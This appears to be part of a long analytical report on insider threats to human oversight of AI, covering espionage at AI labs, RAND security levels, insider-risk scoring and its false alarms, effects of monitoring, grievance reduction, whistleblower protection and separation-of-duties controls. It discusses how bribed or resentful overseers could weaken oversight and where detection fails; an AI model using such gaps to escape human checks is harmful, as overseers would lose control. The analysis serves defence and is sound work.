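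In November 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admitted to a romantic affair with an executive at another company whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies any espionage, Huang disputes that she was a Chinese asset, and Nvidia's board does not think the affair compromised company secrets, but lawmakers are still investigating. Whether or not she was an asset, the worry in this case is about trust in a personal relationship. The former FBI officer Eric O'Neill told Fortune that staff need a way to step in when the boss won't listen, since an executive who is emotionally involved may ignore the security team (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). His advice applies equally to the head of a radiology department.

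Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It did not say how often this had happened or whether any of these applicants were hired. Anthropic also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could put pressure on existing staff. This warning describes a possible risk rather than a reported event, and companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of.

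An applicant with a false identity is a particular problem for the claim about dissatisfied employees, because she arrives with her intentions already formed, and fair pay and a kind manager won't change them. If she became an overseer, she would lack fitting intentions from her first day. Vetting is the defence against her, but honest staff who come under pressure need somebody they can safely tell.

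### Counterintelligence hiring and restricted offices

AI companies have responded by hiring people who used to catch spies. Ma cites figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, which tracks workforces.

| Company | Hired for counterintelligence in 2024 | In 2025 | In 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not reported | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not reported | Not reported | 16 |

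Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, hiring in 2026 was already about 2.4 times the total for 2025. Most of that hiring probably came before the OpenAI arrest, which happened only about a month before Reuters published the figures.

The numbers show that the companies take espionage seriously, but they are weaker evidence about insiders, because counterintelligence covers hacking and approaches to executives as well as disloyal staff. OpenAI, for instance, was advertising for a global security investigator with counterintelligence as one of the skills. The companies have also been growing, so an increase in hires doesn't necessarily mean an equal increase in protection for each employee.

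Constantin's summary of a Financial Times investigation also describes changes to offices. OpenAI has closed off parts of its buildings with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and has put its private and public meeting rooms in areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab is in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its staff. The company says it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors for insider risk.

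Restricting access to a room is a sensible defence against hidden microphones if the people allowed inside can be trusted. The conference room at OpenAI was restricted, according to 凤凰网, but prosecutors say the engineer still put a device there. Restricting access also does very little to stop an overseer from misusing her own authority, because she is allowed in the room. Monitoring could catch her, but it can add to a grievance if staff feel that their employer suspects them all.

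### Insiders in RAND's security levels and company frameworks

Written security standards treat insiders mainly as people who might steal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the American research organisation RAND, sets out the best-known scheme. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a company could probably stop from stealing a model's weights. The attackers' budgets are rough upper limits for a single operation.

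| Level | Attackers a company should be able to stop | Attackers' budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an opportunity | $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues list disgruntled employees among the attackers at level 3. They also list bribery, extortion and getting a candidate hired as ways to steal weights, and recommend programmes against insider threats and giving fewer people access.

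The levels are less helpful on collusion. A company at level 3 could probably stop a resentful engineer acting alone, but not a powerful state that had recruited her. The state would probably succeed without her too, so the levels don't measure how much difference she makes. The strongest form of the claim about dissatisfied employees is about that difference.

AI companies have built on this approach in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well its models should be protected. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework required protection against most attackers for models that reached its third safety level. But it did not require protection against insiders working for a state, or against insiders who had or could request access to systems that process the model weights,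 even though these are among the people whose help an outsider would value most.

Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. Its new plans include keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI systems to search them for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act, also lists insiders among the threats companies should defend against. It calls for background checks on staff who have, or might obtain, access to the weights of unreleased models.

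These rules cover an overseer who can copy the weights, because she could steal them. But someone who reviews alerts about a model's behaviour, rates its answers or decides when to halt it may never need the weights, so rules about access to them may not apply to her at all. Anthropic's plan to search its development records comes closest to covering her, since a search could reveal that a reviewer kept dismissing alerts her colleagues took seriously. That would work only if the records included her decisions and nobody could edit them.

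Protecting secrets can conflict with protecting human oversight. Limiting how many people can access a model's weights leaves fewer who can steal them. But if a company also limits how many people can halt the model, it depends more on each of them, and an outsider can more easily work out whom to bribe to stay silent.

### No known case of a recruited AI overseer

As of December 2026, no outsider is publicly known to have recruited an AI overseer to weaken human oversight. The OpenAI case involves an AI company's secrets, not its oversight of AI. The bribed reviewers at Amazon did overturn results of a partly automated process, but their job was to protect a marketplace from bad merchants, not to oversee an advanced AI model.

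One possible explanation is that nobody has bribed an overseer, since an overseer's decisions have fewer potential buyers than secrets do. A stolen file can also stay useful for years, while a bribed overseer may be moved to other work a month later.

Another possibility is that it has happened and nobody noticed or said so. If each case had a 10% chance of becoming public (an invented figure), the chance that none of five cases became public would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 20 cases, it would be about 12%. On that assumption, the lack of public cases is decent evidence that there haven't been dozens, but almost no evidence against a handful.

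The true chance could be lower than 10%. A security team can find stolen files and hidden microphones, but a wrongly dismissed alert looks like any other mistake. Companies may also prefer to fire an employee quietly. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said on a podcast that he was "90 percent" certain China has spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bhutia. That is one person's estimate, and even if he is right, spies who collect secrets have a good reason not to interfere with human oversight, because doing so could get them caught.

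## Detecting an insider at risk, and the cost of false alarms

A bribed overseer's decision can look just like an honest mistake, so some organisations try to identify risky staff before they do anything wrong. Researchers have hardly tested these methods against real cases. Very few employees ever betray their employer, so most of the people flagged by even a good method will be innocent. The evidence comes from laboratory, office and restaurant staff, not from AI overseers.

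### What organisations look for

Employers can check computer logs for staff who open files they don't need or copy unusual amounts of data. Coinbase caught some support agents this way. Colleagues may report a threat or a strange request, but in MITRE's test staff didn't report most of the simulated recruitment messages. Managers and personnel departments report behavioural signs, such as outbursts, rule-breaking and resentment about pay.

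Commercial products combine these sources. DTEX (2024), which sells insider-risk software, lists "disgruntled employee" alongside harvesting data and trying to access privileged data. A log can record someone copying a customer database, but the evidence of disgruntlement is usually somebody's opinion of a colleague's state of mind.

### How a risk score is put together

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which ran the phishing test on stressed employees, also developed a method for scoring risk. *Identifying at-Risk Employees* (Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues, 2010) uses twelve behavioural signs that managers would probably notice anyway. It defines disgruntlement as lasting discontent, such as strong feelings about being passed over for promotion, underpaid or undervalued, a definition that includes the unrecognised employee.

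A manager marks a sign as present only if it is severe enough to cause concern. Personnel experts estimated how common each sign was and how worrying it would be on its own. Their first estimates of frequency seemed too high, so Greitzer and colleagues instead asked how many employees in a workforce of about 4,000 would show each sign in a year.

Twelve yes-or-no signs can combine in 4,096 ways, too many for the experts to rate. They rated 110 invented combinations, and software used their answers to estimate the risk for the rest. The result is a Bayesian network, a model that calculates the probability of one thing from the probabilities of others. If nobody has recorded whether an employee shows a sign, the model uses the estimate of how common that sign is.

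Ten other staff at the laboratory, nine from personnel and one line manager, then ranked the signs by importance.

| Sign | Estimated share of staff showing it in a year | Weight when seen alone | Average rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard for authority | 7.5% | 0.34 | 2.0 |
| Disgruntlement | 2.5% | 0.40 | 2.7 |
| Trouble managing anger | 1.9% | 0.26 | 3.2 |
| Confrontational behaviour | 6.3% | 0.12 | 4.5 |
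| Disengagement | 4.0% | 0.31 | 5.2 |
| Not accepting feedback | 6.0% | 0.28 | 6.1 |
| Self-centredness | 10.0% | 0.18 | 6.5 |
| Stress | 3.0% | 0.20 | 7.9 |
| Poor performance | 2.0% | 0.16 | 8.9 |
| Lack of dependability | 3.8% | 0.06 | 9.4 |
| Personal issues | 8.0% | 0.14 | 9.9 |
| Absenteeism | 1.0% | 0.06 | 11.6 |

Disgruntlement came second in the ranking and had the highest weight in the model, 0.40. Five of the ten raters put it first, but two put it sixth. The weights are judgments of relative concern, so 0.40 does not mean that 40% of disgruntled employees will do harm.

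The same ten people sorted 24 invented cases by how worrying they were. On a scale of roughly 0 to 100, disgruntlement alone scored 49 on average and absenteeism alone scored 6. Disgruntlement, anger and disregard for authority together scored 89, the highest score.

To test the network, Greitzer and colleagues left out one rater at a time and predicted that person's scores from the other nine. The predictions accounted for about 60% of the variation in the scores, compared with 25% for a simple count of the signs and 59% for an ordinary weighted sum. The more elaborate network was therefore almost no better than the weighted sum.

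These figures measure whether the model agrees with personnel staff at one laboratory. It could agree with them perfectly and still be useless if the staff are wrong about who is dangerous. Greitzer and colleagues acknowledge this and write that a rigorous test would require recording the signs for several years and comparing the model's predictions with what employees did.

Two of the 24 published cases have identical signs (disgruntlement and disregard for authority) but average scores of 66 and 17. All ten raters scored the second case lower, so the identical signs are probably a misprint.

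The network's scores fell into two groups with a gap between them. Every case with at least one of five heavily weighted signs, including disgruntlement, scored above the gap, and Greitzer and colleagues suggest that the gap could be a natural threshold for closer monitoring. Based on their experts' estimates, if the five signs occur independently, about 20% of staff would show at least one in a given year and qualify for closer monitoring, or 800 people out of 4,000. If the signs overlapped as much as possible, the number would still be 300.

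### Later tests against expert opinion

Later work covers more signs but has the same weakness. For *Modeling Expert Judgments of Insider Threat Using Ontology Structure* (2019), Greitzer, Purl and colleagues had 13 experts rate 202 signs from 0 (no concern) to 100. Seven of them also ranked 45 cases each. The sum of the experts' ratings for the signs in a case accounted for 48% of the variation in the rankings, compared with 26% for the number of signs. The researchers call such results "proxies" for tests in real workplaces.

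They also left out anything that might lower the risk, such as a long record of loyal work, so a score that adds up the warning signs can only rise as a manager records more.

*Psychosocial Modeling of Insider Threat Risk* (Greitzer, Kangas and colleagues, 2013) again compared models with professionals' judgments and added an analysis of personality based on the words people use in emails. Across these three studies, then, the main evidence that disgruntlement is a warning sign is expert opinion. That opinion is worth something because the experts have seen many difficult employees, but few of them can have seen many real saboteurs.

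### Why most flags are wrong

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 of a company's 10,000 employees are working against it. The base rate, meaning the share of all employees who are working against the company, is 0.1%. Suppose also that a test catches 80% of these employees and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones.

The test finds eight of the ten real cases. It also flags 5% of the other 9,990 employees, or about 500 innocent people. Only 1.6% of the flags are right. In general,

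share of flags that are right = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, s is the share of real cases the test catches and f is the share of innocent people it flags. The table shows what happens if the company adds a second check with the same error rates, or tests only its 100 overseers.

| Invented situation | Real cases flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
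|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 staff, 10 real cases, one check | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| The same, after a second independent check | 6.4 | 25 | 20% |
| The same, but the second check wrongly confirms half the innocent | 6.4 | 250 | 2.5% |
| 100 overseers, base rate still 0.1% | 0.08 | 5 | 1.6% |
| 100 overseers, base rate 1% | 0.8 | 5 | 14% |
| 100 overseers, base rate 1%, two independent checks | 0.64 | 0.25 | 72% |

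A second check greatly reduces false alarms if it is independent, meaning that an innocent person who fails the first check is no more likely than other innocent people to fail the second. However, the second check also misses some real cases, so the company finds 6.4 on average instead of eight. Independence is also hard to achieve. If a manager dislikes an employee, the personnel file, the manager's interview and the colleagues' comments may all reflect the same quarrel.

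Testing only overseers leaves the company with about five innocent people to look into instead of 500, few enough to treat carefully. But 98.4% of the flags are still wrong unless overseers are more likely than other staff to be real cases, perhaps because outsiders target them.

Published figures allow a rough estimate of how well disgruntlement works as a test. In the sabotage cases that Keeney and colleagues studied, 57% of the insiders had seemed disgruntled to other people. The laboratory's experts guessed that 2.5% of staff are severely disgruntled in a given year. At these rates, the test would flag 5.7 of the ten real cases at the invented company and 250 innocent people, so 2.2% of flags would be correct.

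However, CERT's larger collection of criminal cases recorded disgruntlement in only 4.6% of insiders. With that figure, the test flags the same 250 innocent people but on average less than half of one real case. About 0.2% of its flags are correct, which is less than twice as good as picking employees at random. The first estimate is probably too high, because people reinterpret a colleague's moods after an attack, and the 4.6% figure is probably too low, because it comes from court records.

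### What a false alarm can cause

In the laboratory's proposal, a higher risk score leads to closer monitoring of the employee, and some people who find out will resent it. If the company in the example stops all eight real cases it finds, but eight of the 500 innocent people it flagged (1.6%) turn against it, it ends up with as many insider threats as before. Nobody has measured what share of wrongly flagged employees do turn, and it must depend heavily on whether a flag leads to a quiet conversation or to a security officer at the employee's desk.

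There is some evidence that clumsy responses do damage. Greitzer and colleagues quote Shaw and Fischer's study of ten insiders, which found that managers often knew about the problem weeks or months before the attack, but ill-considered action in many cases made it worse. Greitzer (2022) lists overreaction and toxic leadership among the bad responses in the critical path.

### Looking for careless work instead

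Neglect is easier to detect than betrayal because it is more common and a supervisor can test for it directly. Suppose the hospital adds ten scans to each radiologist's work that the AI system has misread. As in the earlier example, a careful radiologist catches 60% of such errors and a neglectful one catches 20%. If the hospital flags anyone who catches three or fewer, it will flag about 88% of the neglectful radiologists and 5% of the careful ones. If one radiologist in ten is neglectful, about 64% of those flagged will be neglectful.

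This test doesn't require judging anyone's mood, and a radiologist flagged by mistake only has to show that she can read scans. It would not catch someone who works carefully all year and changes one scan for an outsider, but it does address the route from dissatisfaction to harm that is best supported by work psychology.

### AI-based detection and its test data

AI systems can read far more records than human investigators can, and Anthropic already plans to use them to search its own records. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that AI's ability to detect patterns might help to identify risky insiders. It says that practitioners currently "struggle to identify valid diagnostic signs". Martin and Mercer, who wrote the commentary, develop its argument in a longer paper, *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which says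 that many personnel security practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence".

This makes AI attractive, but it also limits what AI can learn. A system can't easily learn what distinguishes insiders from other staff without records of many real insiders, and organisations have few such records and rarely share them.

Researchers therefore often test detectors on artificial data. CERT has published the best-known set, which consists of computer logs from an imaginary organisation. In one widely used version, 70 of the 1,000 employees are insiders, a base rate of 7%. There, the invented test with the 80% and 5% rates would flag 56 insiders and about 47 innocent people, so 55% of its flags would be right. At the company with ten real cases among 10,000 staff, only 1.6% of its flags would be right. A detector can therefore do well on artificial data and still give a real security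 team mostly false alarms.

Artificial insiders also behave the way their designers expected insiders to behave. This is a particular problem for detecting compromised overseers, because there are no known cases of outsiders recruiting people who oversee AI, so designers have no real examples to copy.

An AI system could still be useful as a second check, since it can look into 500 flags much faster than a person. But if it reads the same personnel file that produced the flags, its check is not independent, and it may just repeat the manager's opinion in more confident language.

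### When monitoring makes conduct worse

Watching staff more closely may cause some of the misconduct it is meant to prevent. *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* (Mellor, 2022) describes two studies of this by Chase Thiel of the University of Wyoming and colleagues. In a survey of about 100 employees, those whose employers monitored them were much more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose.

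The survey can't show whether the monitoring or the misconduct came first, because employers may monitor staff more where misconduct is already common. The second study, an experiment with 200 American employees, deals with that problem better. Participants told they would be under electronic surveillance were more likely to cheat on a series of tasks than those who were not told this.

The researchers' explanation is that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct and leave that responsibility to whoever is watching. In an interview with BRINK News, Thiel describes this as a loss of agency and says people react less badly if they feel their employer treats them fairly. This suggests monitoring would do less damage at the hospital if it told its radiologists why they were being monitored and applied the same rules to the head of department.

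Electronic monitoring appears to have a small effect on average. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 independent samples and found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.09 with counterproductive work behaviour, −0.10 with job satisfaction, 0.11 with stress and practically none with performance (−0.01). Counterproductive work behaviour was far more strongly correlated with mistreatment by a leader (0.51), so a head of department who mistreats staff is probably a much bigger problem than a monitoring system.

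Another experiment found that monitoring can shift bad conduct from one part of the job to another. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored only the quality of their work. Monitoring improved quality only if mistakes carried harsh penalties, but it made the students substantially less punctual whatever the penalties. It had no effect on theft, and 10% of all participants stole. The researchers think the students were retaliating for being distrusted.

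### When monitoring works

The best evidence for monitoring comes from *Cleaning House*, in which Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 restaurants belonging to five firms that installed software to detect theft. The firms installed it at different times, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with those that did not have it yet. Theft fell by 22% and revenue rose by about 7%, or $2,982 a week for each restaurant, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*.

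The improvement came mainly from existing staff changing their behaviour rather than from dishonest staff leaving. This suggests that a good system can prevent misconduct without first identifying the dishonest employees. Pierce considers the software less intrusive than cameras because it uses sales data the restaurants already collect.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Restaurant theft leaves traces in the sales data, so monitoring makes thieves much more likely to get caught. Monitoring does far less to deter conduct that it can't measure, such as lateness when the employer checks only the quality of the work.

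Staff may also differ in what keeps them honest. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* summarises research that distinguishes employees who cheat when they expect to get away with it from those who refrain out of goodwill towards their employer. Strict monitoring may deter the first group but erode the goodwill of the second.

In the bribery model, monitoring raises q, the chance of being caught, but may reduce m, the moral cost. If monitoring raises the contented radiologist's chance of being caught from 5% to 20%, her threshold rises from $175,000 to $250,000. But if she resents the monitoring so much that her moral cost halves to $75,000, her threshold falls back to $175,000.

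Monitoring an overseer's judgment might only raise the chance of catching her from 5% to 8%. That adds $15,000 to her threshold, so a fairly small loss of goodwill would leave the hospital worse off than before. The restaurant result therefore supports monitoring who copies files or edits logs much more strongly than it supports recording everything an overseer does.

### When a complaint counts as a warning sign

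Some of the signs in these scoring systems describe people who disagree with their employer. Greitzer, Purl and colleagues list "Overly Critical" and "Rebellious-Nonconforming", and a category called "Disloyalty". In one of the laboratory's invented cases, Adam is angry because he did not get an assignment he wanted. He holds a grudge and later breaks some company rules, "possibly in defiance of its management". He shows the three signs that together received the highest score, although nothing in the description suggests that he stole or sabotaged anything.

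This is a serious problem for human oversight, because raising objections is part of an overseer's job. That duty also makes complaints less informative. Suppose that 80% of real cases complain to management in a given year but only 10% of loyal office staff do. A complaint then multiplies the odds that somebody is a real case by eight. If 60% of loyal overseers complain, because their employer pays them to find faults, a complaint raises the odds by only a third. A recruited overseer who wants to avoid attention might complain less than her colleagues, in which case an objection would be mild evidence of loyalty.

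Janardhanan proposes a model in which a conflict between a job and an employee's own values can lead the employee to speak up against harmful practices, withdraw or act unethically, with moral outrage and moral disengagement as the mechanisms. A safety researcher who loudly objects to a product launch and one who has stopped caring might therefore have the same grievance. A manager who assesses risk by grievance alone can't tell them apart and will probably notice the loud one first.

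If staff learn that complaints count against them, they have a reason to keep quiet. Suppose three radiologists notice the same fault in the AI system and each has a 50% chance of reporting it. The hospital then has an 87.5% chance of hearing about it. If fear of being flagged cuts each radiologist's chance to 20%, the hospital's chance falls to about 49%. These figures are invented, and none of the studies of risk scores measured how scoring affects safety reports. But unreported faults could easily do more harm than the hospital prevents by finding a rare disloyal employee.

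Greitzer and colleagues propose several safeguards. Managers should receive training and record only behaviour that gravely concerns them. A team from management, personnel and security should review the results and consider the score in its decision, but should not base a sanction on the score alone. The employer should tell staff about the monitoring.

These rules are sensible, but they mostly protect people from careless scoring and do little to protect someone with a justified complaint. "Disregard for authority" could still describe an overseer who refuses an order to ignore a warning. A reviewer would need to find out what the order was and whether the overseer was right to refuse it, and a personnel file written by the manager who gave the order may not include that information.

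To distinguish dissent from danger, an organisation can score what staff do and leave out what they think of their employer. The experts in the 2019 study gave more weight to unusual data transfers than to bad attitudes. An organisation can also keep safety reports away from the team that calculates risk scores. Whistleblower law protects some reports, but an employer can damage someone's career without formally punishing them.

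Even a rule about conduct leaves difficult cases. An overseer who copies documents to support a report to a regulator may leave the same log entry as one who copies them to sell. Investigators would need to know about her report to tell the difference, and if they answer to the manager she is reporting, they have a reason to assume she meant to sell the documents.

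## Reducing grievances and limiting what one person can do

An organisation can treat its overseers better, so that they have fewer reasons to do harm, and can arrange their work so that none of them can do much harm alone, whatever their motives. The evidence on better treatment comes from ordinary workplaces and a small survey of security staff, while the controls come from banking, computing and nuclear security. Nobody has tested either approach on AI overseers.

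### Defences in the German paper

The first version of Ditz and colleagues' paper proposes training to counter social engineering, coercion and bribery. It proposes intrusion detection, audits and transparency to counter insider threats. Although this version contains the remark about dissatisfied employees, it offers no defence against dissatisfaction and leaves incentives, organisational structure and work design to future research.

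Training is a weak defence against bribery, because someone offering the radiologist money rarely needs to hide what it is for. The main use of training is to make sure she knows whom to tell. The revised version partly addresses this by suggesting clear rules on conflicts of interest, a procedure for reporting threats and access to secure whistleblowing channels.

The revised version lists six defences: intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency, training and red teaming (having an independent group attack the system as a test). None of them directly limits what an overseer can do with her own login. Intrusion detection mainly detects people breaking in, but a bribed radiologist already has access.

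### CERT's study of positive incentives

CERT, which collected the sabotage and fraud cases, has studied whether employers can reduce insider threats by treating staff well. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three ways in which an employee's interests can match the employer's. Job engagement is how much employees are excited by and absorbed in their work. Perceived organisational support is how much they believe that the organisation values their contributions, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. Connectedness is how much they trust, feel close to and want to interact with their colleagues. A radiologist could love reading scans and like her colleagues but still think the hospital doesn't care about her.

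Moore and colleagues first scored the insiders in three incidents from −2 to +2 on all three measures. Perceived support was negative in all three incidents, engagement in two and connectedness in one. The negative scores are unsurprising because the researchers had picked people who were angry with their employers, but the results led them to focus on perceived support in a survey.

The survey went to members of a group that shares information about insider threats, and 23 organisations gave usable answers in August 2016, with one person answering for each. Moore and colleagues asked respondents how supported and fairly treated staff generally felt, and how often staff committed theft and sabotage by computer, because few employees would admit to their own misconduct. The questions on support came from an established 36-item questionnaire. Moore and colleagues wrote the misconduct questions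 themselves and could not pilot the finished survey.

Across 23 organisations, those with higher perceived support reported less misconduct. On five-point scales, each extra point of support went with 1.04 points less misconduct (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71), and each extra point of fairness went with 0.35 points less (0.12 to 0.78). Moore and colleagues suggest that broad support matters more than fairness alone, but the two intervals overlap, so the sample is too small to confirm this.

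### Why the survey doesn't prove cause

The same person estimated both how staff felt and how they behaved. A security officer who thinks badly of the employer may give gloomy answers to both questions. Theft could also be the cause of staff feeling less supported, since a wave of it might lead managers to search bags and lock cupboards. An employer that trusts its staff may also monitor them less and so discover less of what they do.

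Only 22% of the respondents answered every question, and Moore and colleagues used statistical estimates to fill in the missing answers. They acknowledge that the result can't be generalised to other organisations, because people joined the survey through a professional network. They also acknowledge that they don't yet know whether the relationship is causal.

They also simulated an organisation with about 1,000 employees, roughly 150 of them disgruntled. If 0.2% of the disgruntled employees attack each year, there are 0.3 incidents a year, or six in 20 years. When they made employees 50% slower to become dissatisfied and 50% faster to recover, the number of incidents halved.

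This result assumes that every attacker is disgruntled. If only a share g of incidents comes from disgruntled staff, and those incidents would not otherwise happen, halving the number of disgruntled staff prevents g/2 of all incidents. The Software Engineering Institute recorded disgruntlement in 4.6% of the insiders in its data, so halving it would prevent 2.3% of incidents. In the sabotage study, 57% of insiders had seemed disgruntled, so the same change would prevent 28.5%. Better treatment therefore looks much more promising against sabotage than against fraud.

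The model also defines disgruntlement broadly. Moore and colleagues took their figure from a Gallup finding that about 18% of workers are "actively disengaged". The personnel experts behind the laboratory's risk score thought only 2.5% of staff were severely disgruntled in a given year.

*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, a later paper from the same programme, describes a 2021 survey of the same professional group, whose members worried that too much control could infringe on employees' rights, reduce trust and drive good people away. It describes the evidence as strong enough for organisations to adopt supportive practices now. That is reasonable, because such practices also tend to improve performance and staff retention. But it doesn't mean anyone has shown that they stop an outsider from recruiting an overseer.

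### Measures against grievances

The cheapest measure is to explain bad news truthfully. In the factories Greenberg studied, theft during a pay cut rose much less where the president explained the cut fully and apologised. An AI overseer may have a special reason to want an explanation, because she could be supervising the system that replaced her colleagues. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* describes an American bill that would require employers, in some layoff notices, to identify AI as a "substantial factor", estimate its share of the job losses and say what they had done to retrain people. Such notices would give staff facts, but not an apology or a chance to ask questions.

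There is less evidence for recognition. The questionnaire on perceived support includes the statement that the organisation "fails to appreciate any extra effort from me", but Moore and colleagues averaged it with 35 others, so their result can't show the effect of recognition alone. An employer also has to be careful about what it praises. If the hospital rewards radiologists for overriding the AI system, they will override it more often, including when it is right. The hospital would do better to praise accurate work on test scans, where it knows the correct answer, and to tell a radiologist what happened to a patient whose scan she corrected.

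A manageable workload more obviously helps oversight, because overseers need time to check the AI's work, but its link with outside attack is weaker. Busy hospital staff were only slightly more likely to click on phishing emails, and one small experiment found no such effect. Reducing workload is also expensive. To cut each radiologist's scans by a fifth without reducing the total, the hospital needs 25% more radiologists, or 12.5 instead of ten. It should probably do this for its patients' sake and treat any gain in security as a bonus.

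Staff also need somewhere to take a complaint about their own manager. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* recommends that employers who punish rule-breaking also offer a confidential grievance procedure, and that investigators look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. These ideas are sensible, but some of the support it cites for this kind of pairing is a theoretical prediction, not a measured result. Confidentiality is also difficult in a small team. If only one of ten radiologists was on duty when something happened, her manager will know who complained. The person who receives complaints should therefore work outside the department and have the power to act on them, or staff will soon stop complaining.

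Careful handling of departures has the most direct evidence from insider cases. In the sabotage study, closing accounts on time might have prevented up to about a quarter of the incidents, even if nobody knew how the person felt. Some insiders got in even after losing their access, so employers also have to change shared passwords and look for forgotten accounts.

The way an organization dismisses people can also add to their grievances. Having a guard escort a respected radiologist out of the building may turn her disappointment into anger. She can only change individual scans, so she could reasonably work until her last day if a colleague approves her riskier decisions. A technician who can delete the whole system should probably lose that access before learning of the dismissal, but keep the pay.

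### Whistleblower protection for AI staff

Some staff object to what the organisation is doing to other people, and neither praise nor a lighter workload will resolve that. Someone who can safely take such an objection to a regulator has less reason to leak documents or sabotage a system. No study has measured whether whistleblower protection reduces insider attacks, but overseers need that protection anyway, because their job is to notice problems.

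The EU's general whistleblower law of 2019 covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants. It requires organisations with at least 50 workers to provide an internal reporting channel. If a whistleblower shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. Since 2 August 2026 the law has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act.

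Postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems leaves a gap in that protection. A radiologist who reports today that her hospital ignores overrides may not be reporting an infringement of the AI Act, because the duty to provide human oversight doesn't apply yet. She might still be protected if her report concerns the safety of a medical device. Staff at companies that build general-purpose models are better protected, because the Act's duties for those models already apply.

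California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that develop the most advanced models, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the law protects safety disclosures only where the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An overseer who notices that colleagues have stopped checking alerts can seldom show a risk that large. SB 53 does not cover the hospital's radiologist, although California's older laws protect employees who report that their employer is breaking the law.

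The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private-sector staff. Senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Someone who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay, according to *S. 1792* on the bill tracker Legisletter. The tracker still listed the bill in committee in June 2026. That month, two of the bill's sponsors proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill. If Congress passes neither before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

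Sayidali and colleagues campaign for such laws but point out gaps in this one. It would cancel a confidentiality agreement only after someone had spoken up, whereas American financial regulators can already fine a company for imposing an agreement that discourages reports. It also would not protect unpaid outside researchers who test models. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) add in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that employees who report violations of state AI law and some contract evaluators could also be unprotected.

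Shares that an employee could lose make her harder to bribe but also more reluctant to report her employer. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A company could avoid discouraging honest warnings by promising in writing that no one will ever lose shares for reporting to a regulator.

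Dismissals are hard to judge from outside. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that further dismissals at the company exposed the risks of self-regulation. Whatever the reason for each dismissal, colleagues who believe that people lose their jobs for objecting will keep quiet, and some may also become resentful.

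### Controls that work whatever the motive

Other measures limit the damage whether an overseer is resentful, greedy or deceived. The simplest is least access, which means giving people only the access their work requires. Meta reportedly did the opposite by letting security guards use its account recovery tool. The hospital can let each radiologist override only the scans assigned to her. If software assigns scans at random among ten radiologists, an outsider who has bribed one of them has only a 10% chance that she will get a particular scan. But access rules that are too tight can also make a system less safe. If only one person can restart the AI system, nobody can restart it while she is on holiday.

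Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody can complete all of it alone. The head of radiology might propose a new rule on when to override the AI system, but someone in patient safety would have to approve it and a technician would put it into effect. This matters most for managers, whose decisions can affect every overseer at once. It also slows changes and occasionally leads to disputes about who is responsible.

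Two-person approval makes it harder for an outsider to find enough willing insiders, but it covers only what people do. A radiologist who deliberately leaves a false reading alone hasn't asked for anything that a colleague could refuse. Somebody else has to reread a sample of the scans she left unchanged. If a colleague rereads 1% of them at random, and always notices a false reading, the chance of catching at least one of k false readings is

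1 − 0.99^k

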